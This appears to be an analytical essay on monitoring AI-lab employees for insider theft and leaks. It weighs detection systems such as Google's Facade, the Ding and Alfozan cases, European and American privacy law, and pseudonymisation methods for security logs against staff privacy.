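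A lab can require two people to approve every copy of its model weights. An employee who wants to steal them then needs an accomplice, and the lab only has to record the approvals.

The main drawback of limiting access is that it slows work down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in a post quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Limits on weights should cause little delay, since few people need to copy them. Limits on code and research notes cause more, because researchers constantly borrow from each other's projects. A lab that leaves access wide for that reason can instead log who opens what.

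### How Google's Facade judges an access

Google has used a system called Facade to look for insiders since 2018. It is a form of UEBA, and Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe it in unusual detail. They wanted software to imitate a human analyst, who would look at an odd file access and check whether the person's team works with the team that owns the file. It works like this:

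1. Google collects logs of people opening cloud documents, querying database tables and sending requests to internal websites and services. Facade ignores what the documents contain, and even whether someone viewed a file or shared it.
2. Facade describes each document by the people who have opened it before, giving more weight to frequent readers. A folder that chip designers use looks like a chip designers' folder, whatever its title.
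3. It describes each person mainly by their colleagues: the people they meet, exchange code reviews with, or share a manager or budget with. It also uses their type of job and length of service. It leaves out meetings marked private.
4. Neural networks turn the two descriptions into two lists of numbers, and Facade measures the angle between them. A small angle means that people with colleagues like these usually open documents like this one. A wide angle gives a high anomaly score.
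5. Facade discards a high-scoring access if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason.
6. It sorts each person's remaining accesses from the past seven days into clusters of similar behaviour, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds these up. Opening one odd page fifty times counts roughly once, while opening five unrelated odd documents counts five times. Analysts investigate the people with the highest totals.

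Google has few known thieves to learn from, and the next one will probably behave differently, so Kantchelian and colleagues train Facade only on ordinary activity. They take a year of logs, about 10 trillion actions, and reduce them to about 10 billion by keeping one access per person and resource in each two-hour period and dropping resources that more than 2,000 people use in a day. Then they create artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's access with another employee's description, with ten mismatched pairs for every real one. The networks learn to tell the real pairs from the mismatched ones.

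Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a perfectly trained model ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access given this person's context) ÷ P(access)

An access is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose evaluation reports for an unreleased model account for 0.1% of all document accesses at a lab. If they account for 5% of the evaluation team's accesses, the lift for that team is 50. If they account for 0.001% of infrastructure engineers' accesses, their lift is 0.01, and an engineer who opens a report gets a high score. This is fairer than flagging rare events, because people don't score highly just for having an unusual job or opening an obscure file that belongs to their own project.

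The filter in step 5 may make an engineer stand out more when she is checking whether another team has hidden a failed test. If a dozen similar engineers open a controversial report on the same afternoon, Facade may discard all of their accesses. But the first engineer to become suspicious would have read the report alone, so Facade may keep her access.

A lab could reduce this problem by encouraging staff across the company to read safety results. Facade learns from past readers, so opening a report with varied readers would no longer look unusual for anyone. The lab could also exclude the most widely read reports from scoring.

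### What Facade caught in Google's test

Fifteen Google employees with an interest in cybersecurity tested the system by spending two weeks hunting for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The organisers gave them goals but no list of files, and told them not to take any data out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to the simulated attacks.

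When analysts checked ten people a day, Facade found three or four of the fifteen attackers and missed the rest. Google has more than 100,000 full-time employees, so ten checks a day means a very low daily false-alert rate, below 0.01%.

The paper's 0.0003% figure is the rate for the single malicious event that Facade ranked highest. Analysts would have had to check about three events in every million to reach it. At 10 billion events a year, that is about 30,000 checks, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that auditing single events all year costs too much to be practical. They also argue that finding one event is enough, because the investigation that follows can uncover the rest.

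The test was realistic because the attacks took place amid real Google activity. But it favoured Facade by assuming that analysts recognise every attacker they check, and by using volunteers who deliberately strayed from their own work. Facade can't detect someone who steals files relevant to their job, so Google relies on other defences for that. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, developed software for the data centres whose designs he took, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Facade was already in use when he began copying in 2022, but the files he read may have looked normal for his job.

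A careful thief could also lower some scores by repeatedly opening the same file or arranging meetings with the team that owns it. But the first access would still score highly, and colleagues might ask about the unusual meetings.

AI agents are a bigger gap for a lab. Facade describes people by their human colleagues, so it doesn't work for agents. If a lab counts an agent's accesses as those of the employee who started it, an agent that searches widely could set off alerts about someone who only asked it a question. If the lab doesn't count them, a thief can avoid detection by using an agent to access the files.

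Google excludes personal accounts and general browsing from what Facade collects, and it explains the method to staff. It also checks that certain categories of employees don't appear too often in the results. Safety researchers would be an obvious category for a lab to add.

### How many alerts are true

A lab with 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year has 1.25 million person-days to check. If its software wrongly flags 0.01% of them, the lab gets 125 false alerts a year. Suppose two of the staff are insider threats and the software has an 80% chance of catching each. It would then catch 1.6 on average, and about 1.3% of the alerts would be true.

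| False-alert rate per person-day | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 125 | 1.3% |
| 0.001% | 12.5 | 11% |

The 1% row matters because Kantchelian and colleagues found that published systems often have false-alert rates of about 1% or more. At 1%, the average employee would set off two or three false alerts a year.

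The 80% catch rate is optimistic. Facade found about a quarter of its simulated attackers, and at that rate only 0.4% of the lab's 125 or so alerts would point to a real insider. Even with ten insiders and an 80% catch rate, the share would be only 6%.

An alert still raises the chance that the flagged employee is one of the two insiders from 0.04% to about 1.2%, which justifies a closer look at the records. But there is almost a 99% chance that she has done nothing wrong, so she shouldn't lose access, a promotion or her manager's trust because of the alert alone.

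False alerts will probably fall more on some employees than on others. The same people tended to rank highly in Facade from one day to the next, and at an AI lab they could well include safety staff who review other teams' models. If false alerts were spread evenly, about one employee in ten would have one within four years.

### Devices and buildings

Device monitoring, including DLP, covers what happens after someone opens a file legitimately, which is where Facade is weakest. In December 2023 Google learned that Ding had uploaded files, and an internal investigator confronted him, according to ABC News. Ding said the uploads were evidence of his work.

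By then he had finished most of the copying. Prosecutors said he had pasted material into Apple Notes and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which would evade software that detects only exact copies of known files.

Labs can make device monitoring narrow or broad. A narrow system records an event only when someone tries to move a marked file out of an approved place, so most employees never appear in it. A broad system logs keystrokes or takes a screenshot every few minutes, and will eventually capture an employee's bank balance or a note to their doctor. Broad recording might have caught Ding pasting text into Notes, but a lab could get much of the same benefit by blocking personal cloud accounts on work laptops, which doesn't require recording anyone's screen.

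Building records have similar trade-offs. An entry log shows only where a badge was used, and Ding's was allegedly used at a building while he was elsewhere. Cameras are harder to fool, but they also show who repeatedly visits the ethics adviser's office.

### Which records mattered in the Alfozan case

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has tested the allegations. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The week before a hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly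 of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release that day on a $1 million bond.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a case that began with a physical search. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* calls the search a security sweep. Sweeps collect no information about staff unless they find something, and this one found the device within about two days of its installation. File logs would not have revealed the recorder, because recording a conversation doesn't require opening a file.

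The building's records then helped identify a suspect. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it, according to the AP story in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. This alone is weak evidence, since many people walk past a conference room. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. OpenAI added a camera after finding the recorder, and prosecutors allege that it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Around the same day, security staff found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. So some of the strongest evidence came from a camera that OpenAI put in a single room for a specific reason.

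For about a month up to 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI productivity agent about meeting rooms and their calendars, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, AsiaOne reports. OpenAI could in principle have learned of the threat sooner from these queries, but nobody appears to have acted on them at the time. It is hard to see how anyone could have, because software that flagged questions about room sizes would flag everyone who organises meetings. The queries became useful once OpenAI was trying to explain a recorder, which is a reason to keep such logs for a few months and search them only when an investigation needs them.

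The chatbot history was the most specific record. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account associated with Alfozan's wife asked how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that some prompts included the unique network address of the device OpenAI found. That address links the account closely to the recorder, but investigators could match the two only once they had the device. Anews' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest in bugging* (2026) notes that prosecutors have not accused his wife of a crime or alleged that she typed the prompts.

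The public filing does not identify the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI held private questions that most employers could never see, sent from the account of an employee's wife. Any lab with a popular chatbot should bar its security team from searching customers' conversations to investigate staff, and should require the team to use the same legal process another company would need to obtain those conversations.

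An OpenAI spokesperson also credited the company's own AI models, saying it had used them "to understand the device and where it had come from" and so identified the employee. OpenAI did not respond to the Los Angeles Times' requests for more information, so it is unclear which records the models processed, or whether a person with the camera footage would have identified the same employee. The claim doesn't show that continuous automated monitoring of staff would catch a spy, because OpenAI used the models only after someone had found the recorder.

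### Software that reads staff messages

Messages can reveal intentions. They can show that an engineer is negotiating with a competitor before he copies anything, or that someone has described a secret project to a journalist. Until recently, no company could afford to have people read everything its staff wrote. Language models can now do that reading at an affordable cost, so employees can no longer rely on the expense to keep their messages private.

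OpenAI reportedly does something like this. Its security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal*, which relies on a report in The Information. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team feeds the text into the system, which has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who could see them. The story comes from a single anonymous source, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. Google's Facade, by contrast, does not read content, although Google has other detection systems.

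As described, OpenAI's tool is narrower than software that scans every message for signs of disloyalty, because each search starts from an actual leak. But it may identify very few leakers. If 300 people could read the channel containing the leaked information, the tool produces 300 names, and investigators have to narrow them down with phone records, interviews or guesswork. The tool also works equally well whether the article is about a stolen design or a safety test that the company hid.

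A tool with access to all of these messages could be used to trace leaks, but presumably also to list everyone who criticised a model launch. Employees can't see what the security team searches for, so a promise to use the tool only for leaks is worth little unless somebody outside the team can check. A lab that wants such a tool should log every search, have someone outside security review the log, and block the tool from legal, medical and safety-reporting channels from the start.

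Scanning all messages would be worse, partly because even a low error rate would flag many innocent ones. If 5,000 people each write 40 messages a day, they produce 50 million in a working year. Software that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag 5,000 innocent messages, some of them probably from people about to raise a concern.

Reading Slack messages might not catch many competent spies either. Ding allegedly disguised his files before uploading them, and the prompts in the Alfozan case came from a family member's account. A thief who knows that the company reads Slack will use something else. The people who still write frankly there will mostly be honest or careless. Careless leaks are a problem, but a lab can often address them with data loss prevention (DLP) software and a reminder.

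### Life outside work

At RAND's fourth security level, a lab would also collect information about relationships and travel, much of which no work laptop would show.

The Alfozan case shows that this information can be suggestive but hard to interpret. Prosecutors said in October that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh, and his phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder. The photographs are directly relevant to the charge. A month later, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, though the royal contact and the ticket had seemed to suggest it.

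OpenAI could have learned about some of his Saudi ties without searching his phone. He was publicly listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, and he had said on a podcast that he might eventually go home to work. Many foreign engineers have similar ties and plans. A lab that treated them as warning signs would mostly flag immigrants with successful friends, and it would miss any thief without foreign connections.

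Searches of personal phones also expose the people at the other end of the conversation, such as an outside auditor or a lawyer. OpenAI's investigators asked Wang and two other safety researchers to unlock their phones during a leak inquiry, according to the Hindustan Times account of the researchers' firing. A lab can reasonably require staff with access to its most valuable secrets to declare outside jobs and investments. It should seek more information only when it has specific evidence against a specific person, and police with a warrant are usually better placed to collect that information.

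### Legal limits in the EU, UK and US

European law turns the scale of intrusiveness into something close to a legal test. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal ground for monitoring, must tell staff about it, and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Consent rarely counts, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most companies rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which justify monitoring only if no less intrusive measure would work and employees' interests don't outweigh the company's. A lab that reads everyone's messages but leaves its code open to the whole company would struggle to meet the first condition, because it could restrict access to the code instead. High-risk monitoring also requires a written impact assessment beforehand. All these rules still apply if the employer replaces names with codes.

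The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between knowing that someone sent a message and reading it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after reading his chats, including intimate ones with his fiancée. The company had banned personal use of its systems but had apparently not warned him that it might read his messages. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how extensive the monitoring was, and whether less intrusive monitoring would have worked.

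Secret monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the manager had good reason to suspect theft and the filming lasted only ten days. A temporary hidden camera in a room where someone had found a recorder would be fairly easy to defend on similar grounds.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health and exclude preventing theft, so a lab can't use such a system with cameras to look for nervous faces at the exit of a secure room.

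However, the guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns, so it does not cover software that scans Slack messages for signs of resentment. The GDPR still applies to that software. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, so employers will have to provide human oversight and notify staff once those rules take effect.

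The UK has kept most of the GDPR's rules and is bound by the European Court of Human Rights. Its data-protection regulator advises employers to monitor secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime, and with approval from senior management. A business may intercept messages on its own systems to detect crime or unauthorised use, but it must make all reasonable efforts to tell users that this may happen. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring emotions.

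American employers have much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception but allows it with consent or for ordinary business purposes, and companies can generally read messages stored on their own systems. Federal labour law forbids spying on employees who organise over pay or working conditions. Staff who discuss whether a model is dangerous to the public may not have that protection, and whistleblower laws cover only some of them.

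State laws add some limits. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. It requires larger companies to tell employees what they collect and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. California also bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts, including text messages and email, unless they reasonably believe the material is relevant to a misconduct investigation, which may include a leak inquiry.

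A lab with offices in San Francisco, London and Dublin could follow European rules everywhere, or monitor its American staff more closely than the rest. The second option is difficult because software that reads a shared channel also reads what staff in Dublin write there.

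## Hiding names and details from analysts

A security analyst reviewing an alert needs to know, for example, whether the same person opened forty unrelated documents last week and whether that person's team had a reason to, but she usually doesn't need the person's name. Pseudonymisation replaces the name with a code, and masking removes or blurs other details. The evidence on both comes from academic prototypes and commercial software documentation, not from AI labs.

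### Lookup tables, keyed hashes and encryption

Suppose a lab's file server records that an engineer opened a test report. Here is the log line before and after three kinds of pseudonymisation, with made-up codes.

| Version | Time | Person | Action | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 Nov 2026, 14:23:47 | maria.lopez@lab.example | opened | /evals/orion/bio-test-3.pdf |
| Lookup table | 12 Nov 2026, 14:23:47 | STAFF-4471 | opened | /evals/orion/bio-test-3.pdf |
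| Keyed hash | 12 Nov 2026, 14:23:47 | 9c1f7ae2 | opened | /evals/orion/bio-test-3.pdf |
| Encryption | 12 Nov 2026, 14:23:47 | kX8vQ2mTzR41 | opened | /evals/orion/bio-test-3.pdf |

With a lookup table, software picks a random code for each person and stores the code with the name. The code has no mathematical connection to the name, so nobody can work out the name without the table, but anyone who copies the table learns every name. Every system that writes logs also has to consult the same table, or the same person will have one code on the file server and another in the chat logs.

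A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and running the function backwards is impractical. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so two log systems that share the key will give Lopez the same code without contacting each other. To find out who 9c1f7ae2 is, someone with the key calculates the code for every address in the staff directory and looks for a match.

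Encryption lets the key holder recover the address without a directory. If the software encrypts an address the same way each time, the result works as a lasting pseudonym. Most modern encryption adds fresh randomness, so Lopez's address looks different in every record and an analyst can't tell when two events involve the same person.

A hash without a key gives almost no protection. An attacker with a directory of 3,000 staff addresses can hash them all in a fraction of a second and compare the results with the log. A deliberately slow hash function doesn't help much, because even at one second per address the job takes 50 minutes. Without a directory, the attacker can guess likely combinations of first and last names. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) warns against unkeyed hashes for this reason. *FLAIM* (Slagell, Lakkaraju and Luo, 2006) points out that the same attack works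 on computers' network addresses. The older kind, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker can hash every one. Protection therefore depends entirely on keeping the key secret, and a lab has to keep it away from the people who read the logs.

### How long a pseudonym should last

Software that learns what is normal for each employee needs linkability, the ability to connect different records about the same person. A pseudonym that never changes, such as STAFF-4471, makes this possible. But after a year, that pseudonym is attached to a detailed history of someone's projects, working hours and contacts, and a single mistake that reveals the person's name exposes all of it. Zimmer and colleagues warn that such profiles become more accurate over time, and that the chance of someone identifying the person grows.

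If an employee's pseudonym changes every week, accidentally identifying them exposes only one week of activity, but slow theft becomes harder to detect. Suppose an alert goes off when someone copies 100 restricted files in a month, and an employee copies 40 a week. A lasting pseudonym would trigger the alert in the third week, but with weekly pseudonyms no count would exceed 40 and the alert would never go off. Linwei Ding copied Google's files over about 11 months, so monthly pseudonyms would have spread his copying across roughly a dozen pseudonyms.

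Microsoft's insider-risk product, Purview, compares employees with their peers over the past 30 days to find people who gradually gather and share confidential data, according to Christl's *Employees as Risks* (2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs. It couldn't do this if names were replaced with codes that changed weekly. Google's Facade describes employees by their colleagues. It could in principle run on codes, but calendars, code reviews and organisation charts would all have to use the same ones, and people are easy to recognise from a map of who works with whom.

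Zimmer and colleagues also propose a budget that gives a person a new code after a set number of records. This seems a poor defence against bulk theft. With a budget of 1,000 records, someone who downloads 5,000 files would look like five people, while a colleague who opens ten files a day would keep one code for months.

A lab can avoid much of the conflict by giving the software and the analysts different codes for the same person. The software keeps a lasting code so that it can learn, while analysts see a new code for each case, with a summary of relevant past behaviour. An analyst then can't connect this month's alert with last year's. She also can't see that the same person has already had four false alerts, so the software would have to show her that.

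### From pseudonymous audit to Proteus

Researchers first put pseudonyms in security logs to protect computer users from their own system administrators. Zimmer and colleagues recount that in 1997 Sobirey, Fischer-Hübner and Rannenberg described an intrusion detection system that encrypted each user name the same way across a network. In later designs, a privacy officer helps reveal the user's name when an alert looks suspicious, according to Slagell and Yurcik's *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy*.

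In 2000 Biskup and Flegel proposed automating the decision to reveal someone's identity. Their system attaches a fragment of a longer-lasting pseudonym to each relevant event. An auditor who collects enough fragments can reconstruct the pseudonym, so people stay hidden unless they set off many alerts. At a lab, such a rule could expose an engineer who opens six other teams' safety reports just as it would expose a thief.

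Zimmer and colleagues designed PEEPLL partly for catching insiders, and they divide the work so that no central office knows everyone's name. It works like this:

1. A small program at each source of logs finds the employee's address and turns it into a keyed hash. These programs share a key.
2. The program sends the hash to a central vault, which does not have the key.
3. The vault looks up the hash and returns that person's random code, or creates one.
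4. The program puts the code in place of the address and passes the record on for analysis.

The vault never receives addresses and the analysts get only codes. But the program at each source handles both, and Zimmer and colleagues accept that nothing in the design stops it from keeping a list matching them. They have to assume that the separate parts won't combine their data, though in a lab the same IT department might run all of them.

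PEEPLL can also make old links expire. At the start of each period, the vault deletes its table and the programs change how they calculate the hashes. Either step alone breaks the link, so one honest party can enforce the limit. The drawback is that nobody can look up an old code in the vault when an investigation starts late.

The only measurement Zimmer and colleagues report concerns a further refinement, blurring the vault's index so that each request matches several entries. This hides from the vault whose code a program requested. In a table of 100 entries, they measured how the average number of matches changed with the amount of blur. They did not test whether analysts could still catch anyone, and they left the procedure for revealing names to later work.

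*Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer. It describes a system for Android devices, whose logs often contain email addresses and locations. The design is based on the observation that investigators need to connect events but don't need names to do it.

1. When an app writes an email address to the log, the device replaces it with a keyed hash. The hash key never leaves the device.
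2. The device encrypts the hash with a key that changes every day, and adds randomness. Someone who copies the logs can't tell which records concern the same address.
3. For an investigation, the device releases enough information to decrypt the hashes from a chosen date up to the present. The investigator can now connect events, but still sees no addresses.
4. The device changes its main key, so the investigator can't read later records.

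Goutam and colleagues ran 30.3 million log entries through a prototype, which increased storage by only 2.41%. On two phones and a tablet, the median delay was only 0.2 milliseconds per message, and most of the processing went into finding the personal details rather than protecting them. They simulated the security hardware the design relies on, and they did not measure whether investigators working from the protected logs miss more attacks.

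Proteus would suit a lab better for investigations than for everyday monitoring. Goutam and colleagues intend it for a few devices that already look suspicious, so something else has to raise the first alert. Each device also has its own hash key, so Lopez would have one code on her laptop and another on her phone. To follow her from her laptop to a code server, a lab would need a shared key and would have to protect it.

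The published algorithm may also have a weakness. Goutam and colleagues say that a thief who seizes a device's current keys can't read logs from earlier days. But the device also keeps the main key, which it uses to rebuild old daily keys for investigators. A thief who took the main key could apparently rebuild those daily keys too, and read the logs back to the last time the device released them.

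### Masking text, file names, screenshots and times

Replacing a name with a code leaves the rest of the record readable. Masking hides those other details, but each mask leaves the analyst with less information.

| Detail | Possible mask | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Remove it, but keep the length and whether the recipient is outside the company | Whether the message offers secrets or arranges lunch |
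| File name | Replace it with a label such as "model weights", or with a keyed hash | Why someone might want this particular file |
| Screenshot | Blur it, or keep only the name of the program in use | Nearly everything that made the screenshot worth taking |
| Exact time | Remove the hour, shift every time, or keep only the order of events | Night work, matches with door records, or the speed of copying |

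Some masks also remove the links between records. Goutam and colleagues give the example of repeated login attempts. If software replaces every address with the same label, twenty attempts by one person look the same as one attempt each by twenty people, though only the first is likely to worry an analyst. A keyed hash keeps the difference visible. If file names are hashed too, an analyst can see that three people opened the same document without seeing its title.

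For most files, though, a label is more useful than a hash. The analyst can see that someone copied model weights rather than a canteen menu, but can't see titles such as "complaint about my manager". Someone has to assign the labels, and a lab that labels files badly will get bad alerts.

Slagell and colleagues describe three ways to mask timestamps. The first removes the hour and minute but keeps the date, so an analyst can't see that someone works at 3 a.m. The second shifts every time by the same secret amount. This preserves the gaps between events, but anyone who knows when one event really happened, such as a company-wide outage, can work out the shift. The third keeps only the order of events. It hides the most, but it also makes two thousand downloads in an hour look the same as two thousand over a year, which would hide one of the best signs of theft.

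Screenshots are harder to mask than anything else. Blurring the whole picture makes it useless, and software that blurs only names and private messages has to recognise them first. A lab that can't do this reliably has a good reason not to take screenshots. Text has a milder version of the same problem. Goutam and colleagues found personal details by searching for standard patterns, such as the form of an email address, and acknowledge that some will slip through.

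An organisation can also mask different details for different readers, which was one of the main aims of FLAIM. First-line analysts could see labels and dates, while an investigator with an open case could see exact times and, if necessary, the text.

### How 11.6 bits identify one employee

Masking matters because ordinary details can identify someone as surely as a name does. Each bit of information halves the number of people who fit a description, so singling out one person among 3,000 takes about 11.6 bits (log₂ 3,000), which an analyst can collect quickly.

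| What the analyst notices | Staff who still fit | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3,000 | 0 |
| The code opens one team's private folder every day | 12 | log₂ (3,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 8.0 bits |
| The code was inactive for one week, when only one of the team was on leave | 1 | log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits |

The analyst needs only the staff directory and the team's shared calendar, which every employee can open in many companies. Removing the hour from each record wouldn't stop her, because the dates alone would still show a week's absence. Changing the pseudonyms every week would prevent this, since no code would last long enough to show a gap.

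The leave won't always be enough to identify the person. If three of the twelve were away in the same week, it supplies only 2 bits and leaves three candidates. A project name may then identify the person, if only one of the three works on Orion. But if the whole team works on Orion, the name adds nothing to what the folder already revealed, so an analyst can't simply add up the bits from every clue.

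Analysts who can read messages may also recognize the sender's writing style. Suppose one employee in twenty uses British spelling and ends messages with "cheers". Seeing that style gives the analyst about 4.3 bits of information about the sender's identity. In a team of 12, there is a 57% chance that nobody else writes this way, if style is unrelated to team. Colleagues who have read someone's messages for years will often identify them more reliably than this, and a language model could compare the text with everything else in the company's chat system.

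This kind of matching has long worked outside workplaces. *Privacy Interpretation of Behavioural-based Anomaly Detection Approaches* (Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2020) describes how a researcher found the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous health insurance data by matching postcodes, birth dates and sex against the public voter roll. A lab's analysts may not need a second dataset, because they already work beside the people in their data.

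An analyst can also identify a colleague by causing a recognisable event in the logs. Slagell and Yurcik describe outsiders who send recognisable traffic to a network and later find it in the anonymised logs. Similarly, an analyst who wants to know which code stands for a colleague could ask him to open an obscure file at 2.07 p.m. and then search for that event.

One common defence is k-anonymity, a rule that at least k people must share every combination of identifying details the analyst sees. With k set at 20, the analyst could not see which team of 12 a code belonged to. The rule can work for summaries, but it is much harder to apply to a log in which the series of files each person opens soon becomes unique.

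A lab can also watch for analysts whose searches single out individuals. Khan and colleagues tested whether existing security software could recognise such searches of a hospital database. The software caught 13 of 15 violations, but it missed a search that isolated one patient by birth year and city, because searches of that form were routine. At a lab, looking up everything done under one code last week would probably seem routine too.

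### Who can switch off the pseudonyms in Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview, a commercial product, replaces the names of flagged employees with pseudonyms. When a policy flags an employee called Grace Taylor, for example, the analyst sees a code such as AnonIS8-988. According to Microsoft's privacy guide, pseudonyms are on by default for analysts and investigators, and they also hide job title, department and location. Purview also assigns writing policies and opening cases to separate roles by default, so neither role can do both.

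An administrator can turn off the pseudonyms on a settings page. Purview then shows the names of everyone with a current or past alert, according to Microsoft's instructions for the setting. So a lab that promised its staff pseudonyms last year could still reveal the names attached to last year's alerts.

Even with the setting on, names still appear inside files, in the metadata of files and activities, and on the dashboard of an AI agent that ranks alerts for analysts. They also appear in alerts that a company sends to other software or to Microsoft's tool for legal searches. Purview's data risk graph doesn't work with pseudonyms on, which gives a security team a reason to want them off.

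Microsoft's customer notice *MC1304292* (May 2026) announced that analysts would be able to read employees' prompts to AI models, and the replies, while names stay hidden. The feature is on by default and applies to conversations linked to a sign of risk. *Microsoft Purview*, from the German technology site heise, sharply criticizes the update as a way to unmask people despite the pseudonyms, and compares the promise to preserve privacy to a square circle.

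Microsoft says names stay hidden until an authorised analyst reveals them, but the text of a prompt can still identify its writer. An engineer who asks a model to help word a complaint about a cancelled safety test will probably mention the test, the team and the manager. AI lab staff write a great many prompts, so a lab that used this feature would have to mask the text as well or accept that hiding names protects staff very little.

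Christl accepts that Purview's pseudonyms offer some protection against arbitrary spying by unauthorised staff. His main objection is that they barely limit the company's ability to single people out, since someone with permission can always see the name. He also points out that the setup Microsoft describes as the easiest way to get started gives a single role access to almost everything, which removes the separation between policy writers and investigators.

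Other Microsoft products protect names less. Sentinel collects security logs from across a company and can receive alerts from Purview, but Christl found no option in it to show codes instead of names. Defender for Cloud Apps can encrypt user names, but an administrator can enter an employee's real name, get the code and read that person's records, so the encryption does not protect an employee whom someone has already decided to investigate.

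Christl worked from manuals, training videos and marketing material, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so he shows what the software allows, not how often companies abuse it. A body that represents Austrian employees funded his work, but Microsoft's own instructions confirm his central point about Purview. Purview logs what administrators and investigators do, and customers can't disable the log, but Christl doubts that staff can trust a company to audit itself. He recommends that employee representatives or people independent of management do the auditing.

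### Pseudonymised records in European law

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. Under the guidelines, an organisation should decide who must not learn people's identities, then make sure that this group can't get hold of the key or work out identities from other details. A lab that gives analysts coded logs along with the team calendar would struggle to meet that standard.

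Pseudonymisation can help an employer show that it collects no more data than it needs, keeps records secure and has a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. But the GDPR still applies, and the draft treats coded data as personal even when a different organisation holds the key.

The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the board could match the codes to people. The court ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

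The case arose under the data-protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The ruling helps outside contractors more than employers. A security firm that receives coded door records and has no staff directory might not be handling personal data. It probably is handling personal data if it also receives chat messages full of first names and project titles.

A lab that keeps the key is always handling personal data, and it usually has to give staff copies of their records on request. The court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting organisation knows. A lab therefore can't avoid telling staff about an outside contractor just because the contractor sees only codes.

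### Curious analysts and determined employers

Pseudonyms make casual snooping harder. An analyst curious about her former boss can't look him up by name, as long as the software won't convert the name to his pseudonym for her. Pseudonyms also limit the damage if someone steals the logs but not the key that links pseudonyms to names.

Pseudonyms should also reduce bias. After the Ding case, an analyst might judge the same upload more harshly when it comes with a Chinese name. Microsoft says its pseudonyms help prevent bias, but cites no test. The claim is plausible, and a lab could check it by giving analysts the same alerts with and without names and comparing their decisions.

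Hiding too much could lead analysts to unmask more employees. If the software conceals an employee's department, the analyst may not realise that someone reading evaluation reports works in evaluations, and may unmask her to rule her out. Showing a broad job category that 800 of the 3,000 staff share would reveal only about 1.9 bits of information about her identity and prevent many of these unmaskings.

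Replacing names with codes should reassure staff who worry about junior analysts. But an engineer who has read a hidden test result is more likely to worry about the executives who hid it, and they can tell whoever holds the key linking codes to names to look her up. If a lab traced a leak by listing everyone who had opened a document, codes would delay the search only for about as long as that request takes. Splitting the key among several people helps only if at least one of them is free to refuse.

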